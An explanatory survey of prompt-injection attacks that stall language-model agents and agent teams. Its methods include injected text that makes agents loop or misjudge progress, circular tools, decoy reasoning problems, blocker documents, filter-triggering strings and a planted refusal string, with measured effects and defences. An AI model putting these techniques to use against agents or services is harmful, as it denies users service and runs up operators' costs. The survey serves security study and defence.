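# Denial-of-service and blocking injections in teams of language-model agents

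## What does it mean to deny service to a team of AI agents?

A denial-of-service attack is an attempt to stop a computer service from working for its users. In the classic version, the attacker sends a website more requests than its machines can answer, and ordinary visitors get no response. Services built on language models have a further weakness because they act on text, some of which comes from strangers. An attacker who can place text on a web page, in an email or in an online tool's reply may be able to stall such a service without flooding it with requests. When several models work together and read each other's messages, the stall can also reach models that never read the attacker's text directly.

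### Agents and teams

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads its context, which is the text accumulated so far, decides on a next step, acts through a tool such as a web browser, and judges whether its task is finished. If it isn't, the loop repeats. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into six steps. The agent receives its prompts, may look up documents in a reference database, may reason about a plan, and writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to give it. The surrounding software executes the call. The result then goes into the context, and the loop returns to the second step.

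The number of passes through this loop is not fixed in advance. The model uses the text in its context to decide whether to continue. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that the model usually cannot see what the run has cost so far. The surrounding software holds that figure, and unless the software passes it on, the model tends to choose whatever step looks like progress on the task.

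An agent team is several agents that work on a task by sending each other messages. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes teams in which a manager agent hands work to executor agents, and others in which the agents organise the workflow themselves. For example, a team of four might prepare a report for a client. A planner breaks the question into parts, a researcher searches the web and takes notes, a writer turns the notes into a draft, and a reviewer checks the draft. The reviewer returns a weak draft to the researcher for more evidence and passes a good one to the planner, who delivers it to the client.

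The graph of which agents may send messages to which others is the team's topology. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, write it as $T = (A, E)$, where $A$ is the set of agents and $E$ is a set of pairs; a pair belongs to $E$ if its two agents may exchange information or pass on instructions. They ran attacks on five shapes:

- a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next;
- a cycle or ring, which is a chain whose last agent writes to the first;
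- a tree, where work branches out from one agent to several, and from those to others;
- a star, where every message goes through one agent in the middle;
- a random graph.

The four agents in the report team form a ring, with a shortcut from the reviewer back to the researcher. A message from any agent can therefore reach all the others, directly or through other agents. In a one-way chain, trouble at the first agent could still spread to all the others, but trouble at the last would stay there.

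### How hostile text gets in

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's input. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in something the agent will fetch, such as a web page, a document or a tool's reply. Wang and colleagues add a supply-chain route, through the reference database or the model's training data.

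An agent puts the developer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever its tools return into a single context, whereas an ordinary program can keep commands and data in separate channels. Developers mark off the parts with separators, but the model processes them as one sequence. Wang and colleagues trace the vulnerability to the lack of any enforced difference in privilege between the parts. A passage on a web page can imitate the form and tone of a legitimate instruction, and the model may follow it.

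Suppose the researcher opens an otherwise ordinary page on the client's subject, where the attacker has left a passage addressed to any model that reads it. The attacker has no password and has never contacted the client. The researcher's context now contains both the planner's request and the attacker's passage. If the researcher copies the passage into its notes, or writes notes influenced by it, the effect reaches the writer through notes the writer is supposed to use.

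### Three security aims

Security engineers commonly sort attacks by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means data and actions stay as their owners intended. Availability means the service works when people need it.

A hijacking injection makes an agent do something the attacker wants. If the page leads the researcher to put a false figure in its notes, the attack damages integrity; if it leads the researcher to send the client's files to a stranger, it also breaches confidentiality. An availability attack aims instead to stop the service, slow it down or make it too expensive to run.

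Researchers have written much more about hijacking than about denial of service. Wang and colleagues had collected 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks by October 2025, and they classed 30 as attacks on integrity, four as attacks on confidentiality and two as attacks on availability. Both availability papers dealt with the step-by-step reasoning of models. The count probably understates interest in availability, because the search terms were "prompt injection attacks" and "LLM agent attacks", and work on wasted computing often uses other terms. For example, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that induce models to generate far more text than they need to.

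The three aims classify attacks by purpose, and a single technique can serve any of them. A passage hidden in a page might be worded to steal files or to stall the team. An availability attack can also work while the agent stays on its task. *Persistent Billable State* describes tool replies that are plausible, correctly formatted and on topic, and cause harm only by making the job longer and more expensive. A filter that checks for instructions that conflict with the user's request could easily miss them.

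### A refusal, an empty message and a loop

What happens to the report depends on what the passage gets the researcher to do.

An injected passage may make the material look forbidden or dangerous, so that the researcher refuses to continue. The writer then receives the refusal instead of notes. Depending on how the developer built the team, the planner may leave a gap in the report, send the researcher out again to find the same page, or abandon the job. An abandoned run is short and costs little, but it leaves the client without a report.

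The passage may instead lead the researcher to answer with a fixed, empty message containing an instruction to repeat it. The writer receives this message instead of notes and passes it on, so the reviewer gets it instead of a draft, and the planner gets it instead of a finished report. Every agent is still running and every message arrives, but the messages contain no work. An agent is blocked when it keeps answering the injected message and no longer does its own task. Zhou and colleagues formally define an agent as blocked if, from some moment on, it returns the same blocking response every time it receives the malicious prompt. In their tests on GPT-4o-mini and other models of that period, a message built to be repeated often spread from one agent to most of a team.

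A loop looks more like normal work, because no agent refuses anything and any single message would look reasonable to a person who read it. The page offers a plausible fragment of what the researcher is looking for, a lot of padding, and a pointer to another page that does the same. The researcher follows the pointer because another source looks like progress. Alternatively, the passage makes the notes always seem to lack one more piece of evidence, so the reviewer returns each draft to the researcher, and the work circulates among researcher, writer and reviewer until the budget runs out.

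Real attacks can combine these effects. Blocked agents that keep answering each other also use up computing time, and Zhou and colleagues count both the wasted computing and the lost availability as damage. A refusal can turn into a loop if the planner retries without limit.

### Why a stalled team costs money

Companies that offer language models over the internet commonly charge by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Each time an agent calls the model, the provider counts the input and output tokens and prices them separately. Microsoft adds in its guidance on controlling agent costs that the bill lags behind the run, so an operator who wants to prevent overspending has to act while the agents are still working.

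The less obvious part of the bill is the retained history, the earlier messages and tool results that the model needs in its input again to continue. The provider charges for them each time. If the researcher opens a 5,000-token page and then makes ten more calls with the page still in its history, the operator pays for another 50,000 tokens, less any discount the provider gives for recently processed text. Since each call also adds something new, the total grows faster than the number of calls. In a team, whatever the researcher copies into its notes also enters the histories of the writer and the reviewer, and the operator pays for it there too.

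An agent needs its earlier results to finish a task of many steps, and *Persistent Billable State* treats repeated billing as the ordinary cost of continuity. But an attacker who prolongs a run makes each further step more expensive than the one before. Histories are also getting longer. The same paper cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where the average sequence grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 two years later.

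### Denial of wallet

A denial-of-wallet attack harms the victim by running up charges for metered computing. The term comes from serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small pieces of code, called functions, and a cloud platform runs each one when some event triggers it. The platform adds machines automatically as demand rises and bills the developer for running time. *Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) describes how the platform scales up to answer every request in a flood, so the service stays online and the developer receives the bill. The paper defines the attack as "the intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that ends in the victim's financial exhaustion.

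Kelly and colleagues took the phrase "denial of wallet" from blogs and an earlier report on serverless risks by OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. They wrote the first academic analysis of these attacks as a preventive measure, since they knew of no publicly recorded attack. They expected the most dangerous version to be a slow one, in which a program they called a leech would trigger functions indefinitely, at a rate too low for a firewall to flag, and would pass for legitimate traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) likewise finds these attacks hard to detect with conventional monitoring, because performance often stays normal.

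An attacker who targets a serverless application has to send the requests or control machines that do. In the case that *Persistent Billable State* studies, the victim's own agent makes the requests. The attacker controls only the replies of a tool that the operator had already approved, and has no credentials for the victim's model account.

Kelly and colleagues also noticed that the obvious defence, timeouts and rate limits, protects the owner's money but lets the attack deny service instead, because a service that has hit its limit stops serving. Teams of agents have the same problem. The report team's loop keeps adding charges unless there is a spending cap, but a cap stops the team before it finishes the report.

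### Where the attack sits in OWASP's lists

OWASP keeps two lists that are relevant to agents. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, whose latest edition came out in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), covers language models as components of software. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced in December 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers models that act.

Denial of wallet appears in the first list, under the heading "unbounded consumption". OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the entry in the previous edition, defines this as a weakness in an application that allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one use of the model to produce output). The entry lists denial of service, economic loss, degraded service and model theft as results, so the category goes beyond availability and includes copying a model by querying it in bulk. In all six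 of its attack scenarios, the attacker interacts with the application directly, and none involves an agent picking up hostile text from a page.

The category rose from tenth place to sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. According to the new entry, as quoted in the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), attackers can trigger very expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves". The routes it lists include "manipulated workflows", which is broad enough to cover the researcher's page. The rise in rank is weak evidence about how often such attacks happen because, according to Invicti, a vote of practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one quarter.

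The agentic list has no entry named for consumption or availability. An attack on the report team would fall partly under "agent goal hijack", because the page redirects the researcher, and partly under "cascading failures", because the effect spreads to the writer and the reviewer. The entry on insecure communication between agents fits less well, since Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with spoofed messages, and the message that stalls the writer does come from the researcher.

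## How can injected text keep one agent from finishing?

A team can stall because one of its agents never finishes, so the simplest case to study is a single agent working alone. In most agents, the model reads text from outside and then determines whether the agent's loop should end. An attacker can therefore keep the agent busy by influencing the model through that text, without breaking the software that runs the loop.

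### How an agent decides to stop

An agent's loop runs until a stop condition holds. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of stop condition. In some agents, including those built with the frameworks AutoGPT and LangChain, the software prompts the model to judge whether the task is complete. In others, the software looks for a sign in the model's output, such as a final answer or a reply with no tool call. OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces for tool use work this way. Finally, an outside check can end the run, such as a unit test (a small program that checks whether code gives the right result), a comparison with a known answer, or a person's approval.

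The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) ends its run when the model replies without calling a tool, but only after two checks. If the last tool failed, the software adds a hint about how to recover and calls the model again. If the agent's to-do list still has open items, the software adds a reminder to continue. These reminders guard against stopping too early, but a web page could exploit them to prolong the run by leading the agent to add items to its list.

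In *MCPDisCo* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, the model can look for a suitable tool, run a tool, or terminate with a final response. It chooses based on a state that contains the user's query, the interaction history and the results of earlier tool calls. An attacker who controls one tool result therefore controls part of that state, and may steer the model away from terminating without changing the model or the software. If the software prompts the model to say whether the task is complete, the attacker may influence that answer too, because it depends on the same context.

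An outside check is harder for injected text to influence. A unit test gives the same result whatever the agent has read, as long as the agent cannot change the test. But many tasks have no such check. For example, no program can determine whether the report team's researcher has read enough about the client's subject. Xu and colleagues write that the vast majority of production systems rely on the model's own judgement or on signs in its output.

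### Four ways to prolong a run

The simplest attack is to inject an instruction to repeat an action. The 2024 study *Breaking Agents* used this attack on agents of that time, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that it succeeded in causing endless loops over 80% of the time.

A loop of identical actions is easy to recognise. *DeLoop* (2026), a paper on loops that agents fall into by accident, gives a definition. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the result, and let $\kappa$ rewrite each call in a standard form so that differences in formatting do not count. Step $t$ is a repeat if its signature

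$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

equals the signature of some earlier step, which means that the step added no information. In one run, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found as visited, and it got the same coordinates each time. The software around the terminal coding agent catches stuck loops of this kind within three repetitions.

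An attacker can also prolong a run without making the agent repeat identical steps. False signals that the task is incomplete lead the agent to continue its normal work, running new searches and opening new pages. Tools whose results point to each other keep the agent calling them in a circle, and the arguments can change each time. Text that provokes very long reasoning can make the model generate thousands of extra tokens within one model call, even if the agent makes no more calls than usual.

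### False signals that the task is incomplete

Xu and colleagues use the name "termination poisoning" for attacks on an agent's judgement of its own progress. Their attacker controls at least one source that the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared document or a published plug-in. The attacker knows what type of task the agent has, but cannot see its instructions or change its software, and must prepare the text in advance. If the agent finishes in $T$ steps normally and in $T'$ steps under attack, the attack succeeds when

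$$T' > \alpha T,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold greater than 1. The tests used $\alpha = 2$. An agent that normally needs five steps and finishes after eleven therefore counts as a success for the attacker, even though it did finish. The paper speaks of unbounded loops, but what it measures is delay.

Xu and colleagues wrote ten attack templates in four families:

- Progress manipulation makes the work look partly done, for example by adding further stages or by placing the end just out of reach.
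- Cognitive-bias texts imitate an official instruction, appeal to the effort already spent, or cite the habits of experts.
- Structural texts ask for checks on the checks, or make each sub-question depend on the answer to another.
- Reward texts praise the agent for continuing, or give it a score that could be higher.

The eight target agents used the same software and tools and differed only in the model: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-3-Pro, GLM-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-4 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The tasks were 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps of searching, reading and calculating per question. Xu and colleagues ran every template on every task five times, for 3,000 runs per model.

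On average, these fixed templates multiplied the number of steps by 2.33. Praise had the largest effect, at 2.71, and circular sub-questions had the smallest, at 1.99. The effect varied more between models than between templates. GPT-4o-mini took 3.5 times its normal number of steps, Grok-4 3.36 times, GPT-4o 3.08 times and GLM-5 only 1.31 times. The two GPT-4o models, which date from 2024, raise the average; the mean of the other six is about 2.0. A few combinations of model and template shortened the run. For example, Kimi-K2-Thinking finished slightly sooner than usual when the injected text was a request to check its own checks.

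LoopTrap is a program that adapts the injected text to the target. It first asks the agent four trivial questions, each once without injected text and once with it, using a different type of text for each question. For example, GPT-4o normally took two steps to name the largest ocean, but took eight with an injected instruction to verify its own verification. LoopTrap then uses GPT-4o to write three candidate texts suited to the agent's weaknesses and the task, and tries the most promising one. If an attempt fails, it analyses the record of the run and revises the text. It makes up to three attempts per episode and runs up to 20 episodes for each pair of agent and task. It reuses successful texts as templates for later tasks.

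The adapted texts multiplied steps by 3.57 on average and tokens by 3.93, with a peak of 25 times the normal steps. Some of this increase comes from matching the template to the agent. When Xu and colleagues used the single most effective fixed template for each agent, the multiplier was 2.61. The largest difference was on Gemini-3-Pro, which averaged 1.74 with the fixed templates and 4.31 with the adapted texts. A model's resistance to generic texts is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a text written for it.

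The reported success rate of 86.3% is less alarming than it looks, because an agent-task pair counted as a success if any of LoopTrap's attempts, up to 60 per pair, reached the threshold. Someone who plants a text on a web page may get only one attempt. LoopTrap also uses the agent's reasoning to revise a failed text, and an attacker can't see that reasoning in a stranger's agent. A real attacker would probably have to practice on a similar agent first.

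In one example, adapted text delayed an agent far more than generic text did. GPT-4o had to find which two member countries of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have capitals furthest apart, a task that normally took it six steps. With a generic text about coverage of the topic, it finished in seven. The adapted text divided the work into phases, which included listing all the capitals, calculating the distance between every pair and confirming the distances from several sources. The agent searched site after site for a complete distance table, found none, turned to calculating from coordinates, and answered after 24 steps, which a person reading the log might mistake for thorough research.

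Xu and colleagues simulated all tool results, including the sites in that run, so that broken links and changing pages would not distort the comparison. The normal runs used the same simulation, which makes the ratio fairer, but a real site might have supplied the distance table and ended the search. The study counted steps but did not measure accuracy. In another example, GPT-4o had to name a nuclear test with the same explosive force as a certain catastrophe. It answered "Bravo" after reading a fixed text and "Hercules" after reading an adapted one, so at least one answer was wrong.

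### Why some tasks resisted

Injected text lengthened tasks less when their completion could be checked. Text imitating an official instruction multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. Praise multiplied it by 3.71 on history and 1.68 on science. History questions were the most vulnerable overall.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether an agent can tell that its task is complete. An agent can check that a number satisfies the conditions in a question and know it is finished. It cannot check in the same way that it has consulted enough sources on a historical event, so it has little basis for rejecting a claim that more work remains.

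This explanation suggests a defence in which the model that reads the untrusted text no longer judges progress. Xu and colleagues propose an independent module that checks the agent's progress against objective criteria before letting the run continue. They also propose that agents keep trusted instructions separate from retrieved text and give less weight to progress signals in the retrieved text. They tested neither idea.

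### Tools that send the agent in a circle

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a server offers tools and describes each one in plain text. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool and the tool's reply to choose the next step. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of text to create loops. They define a cycle as a series of tool calls in which text from one tool leads to the next call and the agent eventually returns to a tool it has already used.

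Researchers wrote 14 tools with very simple code. Three return repeated text and an instruction to call again with a higher count. Five form a workflow of analysis, validation, refinement, verification and finalisation, and the last stage sends the agent back to the first. The remaining six add side tasks, such as listing alternative approaches, and the series ends with an instruction to start over.

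A reviewer could easily approve tools like these. *OverServe* (2026), a study of related attacks on agents in commercial online software, used a language model to review third-party tools. It instructed the model that tools normally suggest using other tools to fix a problem and then checking again. Its instructions for reviewing users' prompts, however, treat an explicit order to keep calling a tool as a warning sign. The circular tools achieve much the same effect as such an order through a series of ordinary-looking suggestions.

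Lee and colleagues tested each agent with its normal tools alone and then with 14 looping tools added, keeping the requests and models the same. One agent followed ReAct, a common pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and chose from 100 ordinary tools drawn at random for each question. The other was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant in real use, which had 44 ordinary tools and worked on seven programming problems that all the models could solve under normal conditions. A session could last up to 1,000 turns, with a tool-call depth of up to 20 in each turn. The results are averages over five runs.

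The coding assistant suffered most:

| Model in Qwen-Code | Tokens normally | Tokens with looping tools | Amplification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× |

The ratio depends heavily on how many tokens a model uses without an attack. MiniMax-M2 has the highest amplification, but GLM-4.6 used about five times as many tokens under attack. The ratio also depends on the experiment's limits. On five of the seven problems, MiniMax-M2 had nearly the same averages, about 8.1 million tokens and 3,000 seconds, which suggests that a limit ended those runs. Lee and colleagues confirm that several combinations of model and problem exhausted their computing budgets and produced no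 output. With looser limits, the headline ratio of 142 would probably have been higher.

In the general-purpose agent, amplification reached 14.6. The effect on accuracy varied by task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models answered about as well as before but used 2.5 to 10.8 times the tokens, so an operator who monitored only answer quality would have missed the attack. In coding and mathematics, accuracy often fell sharply. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GLM-4.7 fell from 41% to 9% and Qwen3-Coder from 30% to 3%. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 70% to 37% while GLM-4.7 rose from 40% to 60%, though scores on so few problems are noisy.

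This result differs from LoopTrap's, where mathematics tasks resisted attack, and the reason is probably that the attacker supplies the checking procedure in the circular-tool attack. Whenever the agent tries to verify a step, it may pick one of the looping tools. Lee and colleagues argue that it then either runs out of budget or spoils a correct solution through forced revisions. A checkable task probably helps only if the agent can check the result without the attacker's tools. Neither study tested this directly by ending each run automatically when an outside check passed.

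The attack requires substantial access to the agent. The operator has to connect the hostile servers, and the 14 tools made up almost a quarter of the coding assistant's collection. Lee and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download, because they thought causing loops on commercial services might break the providers' terms. Their figures are therefore not direct evidence about GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

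Adding ordinary tools did not reliably weaken the attack. With GLM-4.7 on HumanEval, amplification was 7.6 when the agent had only the looping tools and 14.6 when it also had 100 ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that calls to the ordinary tools interrupt the repetition and make it harder to notice.

They also tried NoWait, which blocks words such as "wait" and "verify" that models often use to begin another round of reasoning. It did not prevent the loops. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 used 15.4 times its normal tokens with NoWait and 9 times without it. NoWait blocks words within a call but does not limit the number of calls, which the looping tools increase.

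### Very long reasoning in a single call

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, and providers charge for it even when users cannot see it. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lengthens this reasoning by hiding a decoy problem in text the model retrieves. The usual decoy is a Markov decision process, here a puzzle about the value of moving between a few states with given rewards. The surrounding text gives the model a reason to solve the puzzle and keeps the solution out of the visible answer, apart from a trivial trace.

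Problems with many small, checkable steps worked best as decoys. Three models averaged about 21,000 reasoning tokens on a sudoku and fewer than 9,000 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a model that can check its steps has more chances to go back and try again.

Under attack, OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, used 46 times its normal number of reasoning tokens on one set of reading questions and 13 times on another, with no loss of accuracy. The attack added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, and the ratios differ mainly because the first set normally needed so few. Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 from early 2025.

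These agents still finish, but they take longer and use more tokens. The extra work can also go beyond reasoning. When Kumar and colleagues put decoy problems in files that coding agents read, the agents wrote extra files to solve them. The visible output of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from about 2,700 tokens to as many as 9,900, though its code still passed every test.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the model service itself by a customer who sends prompts directly. A search program repeatedly adjusts a short prompt to make the answer longer, measuring the answer's length each time. No more than ten such requests a minute reduced the throughput of a test service to as little as 1% of normal.

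A cap on answer length limits how much text either attack can make a model produce in a single call, but a cap high enough to allow useful answers may be too high to protect a busy server. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the service stayed stable with a cap of 128 tokens but not with a cap of 256. A reasoning model may also reach the cap before it gets to the answer, and the operator then pays for an incomplete or empty reply.

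The same cap does little against a loop. If the cap is $M$ tokens per turn, an attack within one turn can produce at most $M$ tokens, but an attack over $n$ turns can produce up to $nM$ (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Max Tokens*). For example, if $M$ is 4,000, a looping agent that writes only 200 tokens per call never comes near the cap, yet it has written 200,000 tokens after 1,000 calls. The model also has to process its growing history on every call, and a cap on output does not count that text. To bound the loop, the operator has to limit the whole run, for example by capping the number of turns.

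## How can injected text make agents refuse, and who else then stops?

An attacker can also stop an agent by making it refuse its task. This ends the run early instead of prolonging it, and the operator's own safety measures cause the failure.

Developers build these measures into the model by training it to decline requests that look harmful. Many also add a guardrail, a separate filter that classes the text going into or out of the model as safe or unsafe. In an agent, that text includes whatever the tools have fetched. If the report team's researcher opens a page with a passage that resembles a request for something dangerous, the model or the guardrail may reject the whole task because of it, even if the client's question was harmless. This mistake is called a false positive.

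The triggering text may claim that the material around it is illegal or confidential, imitate a harmful request, or state that the sources are too poor to support an answer. It may also be a meaningless string that a search program found by trial and error. The agent may respond with a safety refusal or reply that it lacks the information. Either response leaves the next agent with little to work on.

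### Telling an agent to stop

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tested agents on 97 tasks such as managing email, paying bills and booking travel. They placed hostile text in the results of the agents' tools and paired the tasks with different attacker goals, which gave 629 test cases. Most of the attacks tried to hijack the agent, but a side experiment on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, tested five injections meant only to stop it. One told the agent to stop, one consisted of swear words, and one warned that the tool's reply contained illegal material. The other two asked the agent to do something a model might refuse, either solving a captcha or emailing someone abuse. None of the five disrupted the agent more effectively than the main hijacking text, which told it to run an errand for the attacker before starting on the user's task.

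GPT-4o solved 69% of the tasks without an attack and 50% with that hijacking text in place. Three hijacking texts with cruder wording left it at 67% to 69%. The wording of an injection therefore mattered a lot, and asking the agent to stop gave the attacker no advantage. The comparison may overstate the hijacking text's effect, though, because Debenedetti and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the run had no harmful side effects. An agent that did both the errand and the user's task could therefore have counted as a failure.

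One defence disrupted the agent's work more than the attack did. A small classifier scanned each tool result for injections, and the software aborted the run if the classifier flagged one. This cut successful hijackings to about 8% of cases, but GPT-4o then solved only 21% of the tasks under attack, compared with 50% without any defence. An attacker can stop such an agent just by triggering the classifier. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences for their 2026 survey and also found that some refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks.

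### Blocker documents

Many agents answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a model writes an answer from them. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single planted document, which they call a blocker document, can make such a system decline a question it would otherwise answer. A business owner might plant one among customer reviews to keep complaints out of an automatic summary. Users might catch a false answer by fact-checking it, but they have nothing to check when the system says its sources do not contain the answer.

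The first part of a blocker repeats the expected question so that the search ranks the document highly, and the second part causes the refusal. Shafran and colleagues made the second part in three ways, using an explicit instruction to ignore the other documents, a discouraging passage written by GPT-4, or a string of 50 tokens that a program improved by trial and error. In each round, the program tried 32 replacements for one token, put the question to the target system with each version, and kept the version whose answer was closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. A blocker took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 questions to the target system, which an operator might notice.

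The tests used six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of two large collections, one of Wikipedia articles and one of web pages. The model normally received five documents, four of them clean. The optimised strings blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had answered before, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of refusal. Results for explicit instructions varied more, from under 10% to 90%. The passages written by GPT-4 usually blocked the fewest questions. No blocker appeared in the search results for any test question other than its target, so the rest of the service looked normal.

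The strings transferred poorly to other models. Strings optimised on small models blocked at most 13% of questions on larger ones such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Shafran and colleagues optimised directly against three commercial models, they blocked one to three questions out of ten, too small a sample to show much about how well those models resist the attack.

Safety training may make the problem worse. Llama-2-7B ranked most trustworthy of three small models on a public safety benchmark, and it was also the easiest to block. Shafran and colleagues suggest that models score well on such benchmarks partly because they are reluctant to answer, a tendency that blockers exploit. This explanation is plausible, but a ranking of three models is weak evidence for it.

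The optimised strings are easy to detect because they read as gibberish. Rewording the user's question cut the blocking rate to between 2% and 16%, although it sometimes changed the question's meaning. SecAlign, a way of training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, cut the rate to 20% or less. StruQ, an earlier method with the same purpose, weakened most of the explicit instructions but often made the optimised strings more effective.

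This kind of blocker works on only one question. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes a broader attack that triggers a model's safeguards by planting text that resembles a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. The attacker adds an opening designed to match as many different questions as possible.

### Setting off the filter

A separate filter gives the attacker another target. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short strings that would make a filter reject harmless requests. Their program started from an openly harmful request and repeatedly replaced or deleted pieces of it. It kept the versions that still triggered the filter but were shorter and less obviously harmful.

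Adding strings of about 30 characters to the end of safe requests made Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, block more than 97% of them. The rate fell to between 82% and 84% when the strings were inserted at random positions. The requests included general questions, programming, mathematics and logic. Llama Guard 3 was also easier to trigger than the first version of Llama Guard, which suggests that its developers focused more on catching harmful text than on avoiding false alarms.

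These figures are for an attacker who can inspect the filter's internal parameters, which is realistic for a filter that anyone can download. When Zhang and colleagues could only send requests and read the replies, they blocked 85% of requests on Llama Guard 3 but at most 16% on GPT-4o. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 blocked 66% of requests on Llama Guard 2 and under 1% on GPT-4o.

The attacker in this study also changes the template that the user's software wraps around every request, for example by exploiting a software flaw. This gives the attacker more control than planting text on a web page would. An agent that passes a fetched page to its filter could be open to a similar attack, but the page's author does not choose where the string ends up, and the filter reads it among much more text. Zhang and colleagues found the attack less effective on long requests, so the 97% figure probably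 overstates how often a planted page would work.

Two existing defences lowered the attack's success rate, but the filter then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected more than 10% of safe ones with no attack under way.

### A refusal string left in public places

Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has run classifiers that can cut off a reply partway through. In 2025, its developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* included a fixed string that triggered a refusal, so that developers could test how their software handled one. Other people soon began leaving the string where Claude would read it.

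aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, reported that Claude ended conversations in which it read a web page containing the string. A file of instructions for coding agents, listed in the code search of the wiki software DokuWiki, includes the string as part of a campaign to keep agents out of software projects. These people were protecting their own pages and code, and the same technique works as an attack. clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes how someone left the string in a comment on a talk page that a scheduled agent read. The agent's sessions simply stopped, with no error message, and it took twelve hours to find the cause. The logs recorded violations of the usage policy, which pointed towards the agent's behaviour, so the first repair was to remove the agent's Wikipedia task. That did not help.

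A document's author may also want the run to end. Olejnik gives the example of an automated review that reads a design document and then checks it against policy. If the document contains the string, the run can end before the checks.

Frichette reports in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that Anthropic had disabled this behaviour by May 2026. The string was unusual because it worked reliably and required no skill. But Frichette also describes a problem that applies to other triggers. If the software stores the conversation and resends it with each call, one poisoned entry causes refusals until someone removes it.

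### Contagion and starvation

When the report team's researcher refuses, the other agents can stop for two reasons. In contagion, the writer refuses too, either because it copies the researcher's refusal or because the triggering passage has reached it in the notes. In starvation, the writer doesn't refuse, but it receives no notes or none it can use. Replacing the researcher can fix starvation. After contagion, the operator also has to find and remove the triggering text from every other agent's context.

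There is little direct evidence that refusals spread from one agent to another. The closest comes from *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, in which He, Lin and colleagues (2025) intercepted the messages to one agent in a team and used a language model to rewrite them. One set of tests aimed to make the whole team refuse to answer biology, physics and programming questions. The teams ran on GPT-4o, and their final answer was a refusal in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the topology, the task and the software.

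The chain was the most vulnerable, refusing in 85% to 99% of cases. However, only the first of its three agents received the question, and the attacker interfered with the second, so the third may have refused because it had nothing to answer, which would be starvation. A team in which every agent could write to every other refused in 75% to 97% of cases. This is better evidence of contagion, because the agents debated the question together and a separate model drew the final answer from the whole discussion. On biology questions, that team's refusal rate in one framework rose from 74% to 95% as He and colleagues made the attacking model more persuasive, so the arguments the agents read probably influenced the outcome. But the attacker kept rewriting and adapting messages throughout the run, and the study scored only the final answer. It does not show how many agents would refuse if one of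 them refused once and the attacker then left the team alone.

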